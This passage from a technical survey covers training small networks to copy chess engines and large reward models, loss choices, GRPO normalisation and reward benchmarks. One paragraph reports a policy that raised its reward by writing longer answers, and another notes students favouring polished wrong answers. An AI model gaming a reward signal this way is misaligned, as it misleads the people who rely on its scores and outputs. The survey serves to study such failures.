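In the ChessBench comparison, a network trained with HL-Gauss agreed with Stockfish on 61.8 percent of moves, against 58.9 percent for squared error. Plain bins, which lack HL-Gauss's normal-curve smoothing, did as well at 61.9 percent, so the gain came from using classification and not from the smoothing. HL-Gauss solved 82.0 percent of the puzzles, squared error 80.8 percent and plain bins 80.6 percent, but with only 1,000 puzzles these differences could easily be chance. Farebrother and colleagues reported a larger benefit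 for the 270-million-parameter network, where HL-Gauss narrowed the performance gap to Stockfish by 70 percent compared with squared error.

Imani, Luedemann and colleagues tested several explanations for such gains in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024). They concluded that classification helps mostly by making the network easier to train, and that learning a whole distribution adds little useful information. With squared error, the gradient grows with the size of the error, so a few bad predictions can dominate an update. *XQC* (2025) proves, however, that the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the network's outputs is bounded.

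In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) give a reason more directly tied to the choice of action. They prove that mean absolute error is better than mean squared error for controlling how much value a policy loses, and that classification losses are better aligned with absolute error. An error of 20 percentage points is 40 times as large as an error of half a point, but it adds 1,600 times as much to the squared error. Rusu and colleagues suspected this weakness in their Atari students.

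Each move's value is a separate training example, and none of these losses compares the moves in a position with each other. The network can therefore still rank two moves in the wrong order when their values are close.

### What a disagreement costs

The network chooses a different move from Stockfish 37 percent of the time, but some of those differences aren't mistakes, because ChessBench arbitrarily labels one move as the best when several have the same value. If four moves tie, even a perfect copy of Stockfish's values has only a one-in-four chance of choosing the labelled move.

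Stockfish's ranking of moves with similar values is also partly accidental. It had only 50 milliseconds to evaluate each move, and it kept its stored calculations from one move to the next, which put the moves it evaluated first at a disadvantage.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) measures how often the newer Stockfish 17 chooses the move that ChessBench labels as best. At its stronger settings, it did so in only 61 to 64 percent of 100 test positions, about the same rate as the student with 9 million parameters. On puzzles, where usually only one move is good, Stockfish 17 found the right first move about 99 percent of the time. With 100 positions the margin of error is nearly ten percentage points, but the gap between the test positions and the puzzles is too large to be due to chance.

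Stockfish 17 plays far better than the student, so their disagreements must lead to very different losses, even though they occur at a similar rate. Mészáros and colleagues provide some evidence from their own 270-million-parameter network, trained on ChessBench's best moves. The table shows how often its choice was among Stockfish's highest-ranked moves.

| Stockfish's ranking | Share of the network's choices |
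|---|---|
| Best move | 56.3% |
| Top three | 79.5% |
| Top five | 86.6% |
| Top ten | 94.2% |

In about half of the disagreements, the network chose the move that Stockfish ranked second or third. Rank is only a rough guide to how much worse a move is, however, because the second-best move may lose a piece in a tactical position, while even the tenth-best may be fine in a quiet one. The network was also not a strong player. Its rating in fast games on Lichess was about 1,500, partly because it had no memory of earlier positions and so allowed many draws by repetition.

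A better measure would be how much each disagreement lowers the win percentage. Lichess sorts mistakes this way. According to *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark that has language models play chess, Lichess's thresholds are a loss of 10 percentage points for an inaccuracy, 20 for a mistake and 30 for a blunder. Ruoss and colleagues did not report how many disagreements fall into each group.

Their tournament ratings give a rough estimate of the average loss per move. The largest network is rated 412 points below the Stockfish version it was trained to copy, so it should score about 8.5 percent against that version, compared with 50 percent for an equal player. As with the decision trees, the losses from single decisions add up to the difference in results. If a game lasts 40 moves, the network loses about one percentage point per move on average.

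The average probably combines many harmless choices with a few disastrous ones. Ruoss and colleagues asked strong human players to examine the network's games, and they found that in most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder could explain the defeat. In one game, the network captured a pawn with its bishop and lost a piece to a simple pawn advance. Human opponents are less likely to find such replies, which may be one reason the network's rating is so much higher against people.

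The network's own scores may not indicate which disagreements are serious. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns by playing against itself. The network chose the wrong move in 6,840 of about 232,000 puzzle positions. In 71 percent of those cases it ranked the correct move second. It often gave the two moves nearly equal probabilities, even though playing the wrong one could mean missing a win.

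### How the labels erase the gap in won positions

ChessBench labels every forced checkmate as a win percentage of 100, however many moves it takes. Ruoss and colleagues show a position where their smallest network could force mate in three moves but played a knight check that led to mate in five. Both moves get the same label. The network carries no plan over from one turn to the next, so it may pursue a different mate on its next move. It can keep choosing winning moves without ever finishing the game, and a longer game gives it more chances to blunder or allow a draw.

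This could still happen with a perfect fit to the labels. For example, suppose an agent wins by stepping through a door and can wait as long as it likes. If it is certain to step through later, waiting and stepping through now both have a value of 100 percent. An agent that always breaks the tie by waiting never wins, even though each decision has zero regret by these values. A discount factor below 1 would make the value of waiting lower than that of stepping through.

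The formula for win percentages also compresses large advantages that don't involve a forced mate. Every advantage above about 1,316 centipawns falls into the highest of the 128 bins, including 1,500 centipawns (99.6 percent) and 2,000 centipawns (99.9 percent). The next table shows what one extra pawn is worth at different points on the scale.

| Advantage in centipawns | Win percentages | Action gap in percentage points | Action gap in bins |
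|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 | 50.0 or 59.1 | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| 500 or 600 | 86.3 or 90.1 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 or 1,100 | 97.5 or 98.3 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| 1,500 or 1,600 | 99.60 or 99.72 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

Under the half-gap rule, errors of up to 4.5 percentage points can't change the choice between an equal position and one with an extra pawn. When the player is already 1,500 centipawns ahead, the limit for an extra pawn falls to 0.06 percentage points.

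Plain bins give advantages of 1,500 and 2,000 centipawns the same label. HL-Gauss can preserve some of the difference if the normal curve is centred on the exact win percentage. But Imani and colleagues' guarantee that HL-Gauss shifts the average by at most half a bin holds only when almost none of the curve extends past the end of the scale, and near 100 percent a large part of it does. Cutting off that part and rescaling the rest moves the two averages to about 99.32 and 99.44, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.33 percentage points to 0.13.

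Ruoss and colleagues use Stockfish to help the network finish won positions. When the network's five best moves all have predicted win percentages above 99, the program confirms this with Stockfish and plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. Stockfish's search therefore probably contributed to the network's results on Lichess. The researchers also set a move's value to 50 percent if it would immediately cause a draw by repetition. The network's trouble finishing won positions may be one reason its rating is lower against programs than against people, since people often resign lost positions and programs usually play on.

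### Choosing a scale that preserves the gap

Using more bins would not solve the problem, because two forced mates would still have the same label with any number of bins. Agreement was 61.4 percent with 16 bins and stayed between 63.0 and 63.4 percent with 32, 64, 128 or 256.

One remedy would discount the value of a mate by its length. If each move reduced the value by one percent, mate in three would be worth 97.0 percent and mate in five 95.1 percent, a gap of more than two bins. But a forced mate in 30 moves would then be worth 74 percent, slightly less than an advantage of three pawns. Reducing the value by only 0.1 percent per move avoids most of that distortion but leaves a gap of 0.2 percentage points between the two mates, about a quarter of a bin.

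A poorly chosen scale can reverse the order of two moves. *LLM CHESS* counts every winning mate as 1,000 centipawns but leaves other scores unchanged. A move that forces mate therefore scores 500 centipawns lower than a move that keeps an advantage of 1,500.

The most accurate forecast may not be the best training target. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) notes that a Stockfish score of +3 means a winning probability above 99 percent. The Lichess formula puts it at 75 percent. A more accurate curve for games between engines would therefore fit every score above +3 into the last percentage point, making large advantages even harder to tell apart.

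Bins can also be uneven. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) trains a network to predict how many steps an optimisation program will need. The step counts vary over several orders of magnitude, so the paper uses HL-Gauss with bins centred on powers of two. The difference between 16 and 32 steps then covers as much of the scale as the difference between 16,000 and 32,000. Van Seijen and colleagues' logarithmic mapping does the same for distant rewards.

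### Searchless chess since ChessBench

Later work still uses the ChessBench networks as a reference, and some of it keeps the same labels. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), for example, trains a different type of network to play without explicit search, but also converts Stockfish's scores to win percentages and sorts them into 128 bins.

The strongest searchless networks now come from Leela Chess Zero. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each square as a separate input and learns how the squares relate in a given position. The paper tests a version with 191 million parameters against the ChessBench networks.

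| Network and method | Rating | Puzzles solved | Computation per move, in billions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, evaluating every legal move | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Chessformer, choosing a move directly | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| ChessBench network, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 |

The network is still much weaker than engines that search. An earlier Leela network with a modest search was rated 2,858 in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, and Monroe and colleagues adopted that tournament's rating scale.

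Chessformer's training labels record how often Leela's search explored each move. If 45 percent of the search's visits go to one move and 40 percent to another, the label shows that the two are close. Ruoss and colleagues suspected their best-move network lacked this kind of information. But Chessformer also differs from the ChessBench networks in design and data, so its success doesn't show how much the labels helped.

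Monroe and colleagues point out that even a perfect network would score well below 100 percent on move agreement, because Leela's games involve some randomness and many positions have several best moves. They also say networks are approaching the limit on the usual puzzles and new tests may be needed.

These networks' strength against people is less certain. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. Miłosz and colleagues prefer to call such networks master-level because nobody has tested them in slow games and online ratings tend to be higher than official tournament ratings.

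Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network further through self-play without search. The reward was the game's result, so the network no longer had to copy a teacher. To keep it from settling on only a few moves, they added a KL penalty for abandoning moves that the original network rated highly. After 2,000 updates, the share of puzzles it solved rose by about one percentage point, and its rating rose by 12 to 17 points, depending on the version.

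In one won endgame, only one of 24 legal moves gave checkmate. The original network gave that move a probability of 69 percent and gave 27 percent to a check that did not end the game. Miłosz and colleagues made the choice of move during self-play less random whenever the network was confident of the result, which raised the probability of checkmate to almost 100 percent. This works because the network's move probabilities can still favour the quickest win when the predicted results of the moves are the same.

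For comparison, Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy directly on puzzle solutions. It improved by 3 percentage points on puzzles it had never seen, about three times the best gain from self-play, but its rating fell by 258 points. It lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original network and won 169. They attribute this to the difference between puzzle positions and the positions that arise in the network's own games. Puzzles test choices where a mistake does serious harm, but not whether the network can reach such positions or play well in the rest of the game.

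## Small reward models trained to copy large ones

A large language model can judge other models' answers well, but it is slow and expensive to run, and reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer it samples. Developers therefore often train a small reward model to copy a large one. The small model's scores matter for choosing among answers to the same prompt, just as a chess network's scores matter for choosing among moves in the same position.

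### What all the answers to a prompt share

The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73 percent, and a difference of 0.1 gives 52.5 percent. If we add a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, it cancels:

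[r(x,y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x,y₂) + c(x)] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂).

The constant can differ for every prompt without changing any preference. It doesn't affect best-of-N selection either, because the same answer still has the highest score.

The same holds for the usual form of reinforcement learning, which maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The best policy is

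π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the policy stays the same. The constant matters only when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to discard every answer that scores below 5.

When a small reward model learns a large one's raw scores by regression, its squared error combines error in the level shared by all answers to a prompt with error in the differences between those answers. As with action values, only errors in the differences affect the choice. The small model can reduce the level error by learning which prompts tend to get good answers, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt.

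### Four training targets

In the table, r₁ and r₂ are the student's scores for two answers, and s₁ and s₂ are the teacher's.

| Target | Loss | Does a per-prompt shift in the student's scores change the loss? | Does the target include the size of the teacher's preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | (r₁ − s₁)² + (r₂ − s₂)² | Yes | Yes |
| Preferred answer | −log σ(r₁ − r₂), if the teacher prefers answer 1 | No | No |
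| Margin | [(r₁ − r₂) − (s₁ − s₂)]² | No | Yes |
| Token probabilities | KL divergence at each token of a written judgment | The student outputs no score | Only as confidence in the verdict |

The simplest way for a small reward model to copy a large one is to predict its raw scores. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025), for example, trains two 7-billion-parameter reward models to predict the scores that very large models give to written chains of reasoning.

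Training the student only on which answer the teacher scores higher removes the per-prompt constant, but it also removes the size of the preference. A pair that the teacher scores 4.02 and 4.00 gets the same label as a pair it scores 9 and 2. The loss keeps falling as the difference between the student's scores grows, so training can turn a near tie into a strong preference. A softer label is the probability σ(s₁ − s₂), computed from the teacher's scores, which is 0.505 for the near tie.

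The margin target avoids both problems, but it still gives little weight to small differences. Predicting a tie when the teacher's margin is 0.02 adds 0.0004 to the loss, while predicting 4.5 when the margin is 5 adds 0.25, even though only the first error can change which answer wins. This is reasonable if the aim is low regret, since choosing the wrong answer in a near tie loses little by the teacher's scores.

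### Matching differences in reward

An early statement of the margin target comes from Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. Their student is the language model that writes the answers, not a smaller reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

so a language model's own probabilities imply a reward for each answer. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and is impossible to compute in practice, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt. Fisch and colleagues therefore train on the squared error between the teacher's reward difference and the student's implied difference, where Z(x) cancels.

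For example, with β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.4 means the student should multiply the reference model's odds of the better answer over the worse one by e⁴, or about 55. For a difference of 0.02, the multiplier is only about 1.22, so the odds between answers with nearly equal rewards should stay close to the reference model's.

A policy with the lowest possible loss provably also maximises the reward objective with the KL penalty. The proof requires training data that cover every prompt and every possible answer, but it doesn't depend on where the rewards come from, so the teacher can be much larger than the student.

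The usual alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. Fisch and colleagues show that if every answer appears in only one pair and the model is flexible enough, this loss has no finite optimum. The model can keep lowering the rejected answers' probabilities towards zero, and may also give the preferred answers almost no probability.

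The experimenters trained summarisation models on biased data. A separate reward model chose the better summary in each pair, and the experimenters selected pairs so that the longer summary won between 20 and 80 percent of the time. When the longer summary won half the time or less, the distilled models clearly outperformed DPO, even though their teacher had learned from the same biased pairs. On an unbiased set of requests for help, the basic distilled model and DPO each won 48.2 percent of direct comparisons, so the distilled models' advantage seems to come mostly from robustness to poor data.

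*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to groups of images generated from one prompt. The method subtracts a weighted average from the rewards in each group, which removes Z(x) for a group of any size, and the loss on pairs is a special case. Both methods have to remove Z(x) because it can't be computed. A separate reward model can be trained without computing Z(x), so experiments are needed to find out whether it should learn raw scores or margins.

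### RM-Distiller

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *RM-Distiller*, using a student with 3 billion parameters and either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B as its teacher. They had four other language models answer 10,000 prompts, then had the teacher score two answers to each prompt from 1 to 10.

Their method starts with the margin loss, which they call margin-aware regression. They then add pairs in which the teacher has improved the worse answer with as few edits as possible, so the two answers differ in quality but hardly in length or style. Finally, they also train the student to predict the text of the teacher's answers, to preserve the student's general knowledge of language.

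The benchmarks consist of pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and the table shows the percentage of pairs in which the student scored that answer higher. The raw-score row shows results for a simplified version of SteerLM, an earlier method.

| Training | RewardBench, GPT-4o as teacher | RM-Bench, GPT-4o as teacher | RewardBench, Qwen3-14B as teacher | RM-Bench, Qwen3-14B as teacher |
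|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 70.3 | 55.9 | 71.8 | 56.7 |
| Raw score | 74.5 | 55.7 | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Margin | 72.7 | 57.3 | 75.7 | 59.5 |
| Margin, with edited pairs | 76.8 | 58.8 | 78.7 | 61.5 |
| Full method | 79.5 | 61.1 | 80.2 | 62.7 |

Training on margins did better than training on preferred answers in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. It did better than training on raw scores in three, by about 1.6 points, and worse in one, by 1.8. Without error estimates, this is weak evidence for either. Learning each prompt's overall score level may add little difficulty here because the scores of answers from four quite different models often differ by several points, unlike the values of an Atari agent's actions.

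The edited pairs helped more than switching from raw scores to margins. Their effect was largest on the hard part of RM-Bench, which compares a plain correct answer with a more polished wrong one. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the student trained on preferred answers got 13.6 percent of these pairs right, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Margins raised this to 19.0 percent and edited pairs to 34.6 percent. GPT-4o scored 48.2 percent as a judge, so the students relied on style much more than their teacher did.

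Zhou and colleagues kept an edited pair only if the teacher's scores differed by more than 3 points, so the training data contain few subtle differences between edited answers. Lowering this threshold to 1 point reduced accuracy on RewardBench from 80.2 to 79.0 percent.

The scores of the edited answers also need some caution. When the teacher scored the original and edited answers without context, it often gave them equal or nearly equal scores. Zhou and colleagues therefore showed the teacher the original answer's score and the record of edits, which raised the student's accuracy from 75.8 to 78.7 percent. But a teacher that has just tried to improve an answer may give it a higher score even if it is no better.

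### Copying a written critique

Some reward models write a critique before naming the better answer. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model, the student, on its teachers' token probabilities. The method is on-policy, meaning the student writes the critique and a teacher evaluates each token. As in DAgger, the student learns in situations it creates itself.

If p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's, the training signal is

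log q − log p,

with extreme values cut off. When the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. With 0.4 and 0.1, it is −1.39.

RM-OPD combines three specialist teachers, for mathematics, code and safety, into one student. All of them start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the method merges skills rather than shrinking a large model. During training, each critique goes to the specialist for its subject, which may also receive written criteria that the student does not.

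The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for models based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Mixed training is ordinary reinforcement learning on all three subjects at once.

| Model | RM-Bench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1 | 77.2 | 54.8 | 57.9 |
| Mixed training | 70.1 | 89.1 | 61.6 | 57.8 |
| RM-OPD | 71.6 | 91.5 | 69.1 | 69.3 |
| Specialist teachers | 72.6 | 92.0 | 73.8 | 69.7 |

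With a different base model, the student averaged 79.5 percent over 12 tests, slightly above its teachers' 79.1.

Averaging a loss over tokens can put too much weight on some examples, much as raw-score regression does. Mathematics critiques are long and supplied 63 percent of the tokens, while safety critiques supplied 15 percent. Su and colleagues reweighted the subjects to correct this imbalance. Without the reweighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety but barely changed on mathematics.

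Critiques averaged about 4,400 tokens with the written criteria, so a one-token verdict makes up roughly 1/4,400 of the loss for a typical critique, and reweighting the subjects doesn't change that. A student could therefore match its teacher closely on average and still reverse some verdicts. The reported accuracy doesn't show how often this happens, because it compares verdicts with the correct labels rather than with the teacher's verdicts.

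### When 3.8 and 4.2 both become 4

In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for images generated from text. Their 27-billion-parameter teacher writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 5. Its 9-billion-parameter student gives a score immediately.

Either model can give a fractional score. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its score can be the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives scores of 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05 for one output, and 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25 for another. The averages are 3.8 and 4.2, but the most likely token is 4 in both cases.

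This matters when training the teacher with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that samples several outputs for the same input and compares their rewards. An output's advantage is

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Here the reward measures how close the teacher's score comes to a human score ŝ:

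reward = 1 − |score − ŝ|/4.

If the human score is 4.5, outputs that average 3.8 and 4.2 earn rewards of 0.825 and 0.925, so training favours the more accurate one. If the program instead reads both scores as the text "4", each output earns 0.875, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Jin and colleagues found that using the average consistently improved accuracy. ChessBench loses information in a similar way by labelling every forced mate 100.

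The student learns by minimising the KL divergence from the teacher's score probabilities to its own. The table shows the correlation between the student's scores and human scores, and the percentage of pairs of images from the same prompt that the student ordered as people did.

| Model | Correlation | All pairs | Pairs with a human gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher | 0.762 | 89.6 | 98.9 |
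| 9B, distilled from the teacher | 0.739 | 88.6 | 98.0 |
| 9B, trained on human scores | 0.530 | 74.6 | 84.0 |
| 9B, trained with RewardDance | 0.518 | 78.2 | 89.7 |

Most of the student's mistakes are probably on near ties. If half the pairs had a gap of 0.5 or less, its accuracy on those pairs would be about 79 percent.

RewardDance, an earlier method, ordered more pairs correctly than training on human scores did, despite a lower correlation. Correlation over the whole test set also reflects differences between prompts, so it can fall even when choices within each prompt improve.

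Jin and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation of the teacher's reasoning. That student reached 83.1 percent on all pairs and wrote about 750 tokens per score. A student trained to copy the teacher's score probabilities reached 88.6 percent with one token. They suggest that a small model can't learn strong reasoning from its own weak attempts. Su and colleagues' student may have had less trouble because its teachers were the same size.

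### Dividing by a tiny spread

Developers may use GRPO to train a language model on a finished reward model's scores. For each group of responses to a prompt, GRPO subtracts the mean score, which removes any per-prompt constant. But it also divides by the standard deviation, which makes tiny differences as influential as large ones.

Suppose the teacher scores four answers 4.02, 4.00, 4.00 and 3.98, and the student's scores are off by −0.04, +0.05, −0.01 and +0.03.

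| Answer | Teacher's score | Advantage from the teacher | Student's score | Advantage from the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.02 | +1.41 | 3.98 | −1.03 |
| B | 4.00 | 0 | 4.05 | +1.59 |
| C | 4.00 | 0 | 3.99 | −0.65 |
| D | 3.98 | −1.41 | 4.01 | +0.09 |

The student's scores make the teacher's highest-scored answer less likely and its lowest-scored answer slightly more likely. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the student gives answer A the highest score in only about half of such groups.

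The same errors are harmless when the answers clearly differ. If the teacher's scores were 8, 6, 4 and 2, the errors would change each advantage by about 0.02 at most. But the squared advantages add up to 4 in both groups, so a near tie influences training as much in total as a clear difference does.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case in which seven of eight answers have equal scores and the eighth scores one step higher. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 however small the step is. When the steps are about as small as the noise, the noise determines which answers training reinforces. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, only the sign of the score difference affects the advantages. The size of the margin, which a student learned to match, therefore has no effect.

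*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. In the two groups of four, the variance is 0.0002 for the near tie and 5 for the other group, so the near tie's minimum noise is 25,000 times as high, other things being equal.

Consistent errors do not cancel over many groups of answers the way random errors partly do. If a student gave longer answers an extra 0.05 points, this would rarely change its choice in groups where the teacher's scores are far apart. In near ties, it would repeatedly favour the longer answer, even though each choice loses very little by the teacher's scores.

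Dividing by the standard deviation evens out the size of the advantages and makes training more stable, according to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). It causes little distortion when a program marks answers right or wrong. If all the answers get the same mark, there is no contrast to learn from, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. If the marks differ among eight answers, the standard deviation is at least 0.35. Division causes trouble with reward models because their scores can differ by any amount, however small.

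Dr. GRPO, one remedy, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*) also dropped the division because dividing amplifies noise in reward-model scores. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the batch's standard deviation is 2, answer B's advantage falls from 1.59 to 0.02.

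Rounding the scores would also remove the noise in this example, since all four of the student's scores would become 4. Rounding would therefore help here, although it deprived Jin and colleagues' teacher of a useful signal. But it would turn scores of 3.49 and 3.51 into 3 and 4, so the problem would remain for scores near a rounding boundary.

### Pair accuracy and the answer selected

Zhou et al., Jin et al. and Su et al. all report pair accuracy, but none reports the error between the student's scores and the teacher's. Jin et al. come closest, but their correlations compare the student with people. Fisch et al. judge the trained language model by its answers. Zhou et al. and Jin et al. also use their reward models to train other models.

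Only Su and colleagues test picking one answer from several, which they do on two kinds of writing. In creative writing, RM-OPD chose the best answer 52.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.0 percent for mixed training. But on pairs of creative texts from the same benchmark, RM-OPD was less accurate than mixed training, at 65.0 percent compared with 67.7 percent.

Pair accuracy doesn't determine which answer a reward model will select, because it gives every pair equal weight. Suppose a student scores 16 answers, ranking the worst one first and the other 15 in the correct order. It gets only 15 of the 120 pairs wrong, for a pair accuracy of 87.5 percent, but best-of-16 selection with this student always picks the worst answer.

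A direct test would have the student and teacher score the same groups of answers, then measure how much lower the teacher scores the student's top-scored answer than its own. Grouping the results by the gap between the teacher's two highest scores would show whether the student's mistakes occur only in near ties. None of these papers reports either measurement.

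## Reward model accuracy and the policy it produces

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, then use it to select answers or to train a policy. Several research groups have tested whether the most accurate reward models also lead to the best answers and policies.

### How RewardBench 2 works

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Most prompts have one correct answer and three incorrect ones. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct answer highest, so guessing earns 25 percent, compared with 50 percent on a benchmark of answer pairs. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench.

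Five of the six subject areas are factual accuracy, precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth, called ties, has prompts with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these prompts, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong should be larger than the spread of scores among the right answers. Only this part of the benchmark depends on the size of score differences as well as their order.

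### Selecting answers and training a policy

To test how well reward models select answers, Malik and colleagues had a Tulu 3 language model write 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. For each prompt, each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks was 0.87.

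They also used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. The two result columns below use different sets of tasks, so their numbers are not comparable.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
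| Built on Tulu, matching prompts, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, matching prompts, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine strong models in the first row, the benchmark score barely predicts the result of PPO. The scores span nearly 19 points, but the trained policies span only 1.2. The correlation between the two is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine models. For best-of-16 the correlation is 0.71, but it drops to 0.35 without the weakest of the nine. Much of the 0.87 correlation across all 113 models probably comes from telling bad reward models from decent ones.

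Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score produced a policy that averages 54.5, barely better than no training. The model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy that averages 60.2.

Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. They call a reward model on-policy if it comes from the same lineage as the policy, and also compare its training prompts with those used in PPO. The models in the last row come from a different lineage, even though Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned from the same base model. All three were trained on the same preference data as some of the strong Tulu models, so the model that training started from is the likely cause. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap, and four other benchmark measures showed the same pattern.

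It is less clear why the starting point matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they started from, but did not test whether this bias explains the poor training results.

Other groups have also seen training go badly with reward models that scored well on benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write out their judgments and have similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in training with both, but one policy collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. That paper also found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better chat performance,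 and that a reward model's particular weaknesses mattered more.

### A test of personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with two answers of similar general quality, but only one meets criteria specific to the user who asked. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9 percent accuracy in its strongest of three subject areas.

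They then used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO, with a small 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the results was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from six models, since random orderings would give a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Their confidence intervals show that they measured each model's accuracy precisely, but that doesn't make up for having so few models.

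Most of the mismatch comes from one reward model with 1.8 billion parameters, which had the lowest accuracy, about 54 percent, but came second in both selection and training. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. The PPO results are also erratic, perhaps because Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty. One policy scored 0.36 in one subject area but 0.02 in another, where the untrained policy had scored 0.14.

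### Why small score differences slow training

A benchmark that checks only the order of answers doesn't measure how far apart their scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this distance affects the speed of training. "Teacher" here means a reward model used to train a policy, not a model that a student copies.

They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that the policy gives to a prompt. Consider a policy with a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each answer, where a higher logit makes the answer more likely. Ignoring the KL penalty, policy-gradient training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

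π(y) · [r(y) − r̄],

where π(y) is the answer's probability, r(y) its score and r̄ the policy's average score. The average score then rises at the rate

Σ π(y)² [r(y) − r̄]² ≤ Σ π(y) [r(y) − r̄]²,

and the right-hand side is the reward variance. When the variance is tiny, the policy can hardly improve.

Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both have perfect accuracy, but the first changes the logits 50 times as fast.

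Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer. The proof has to rule out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly.

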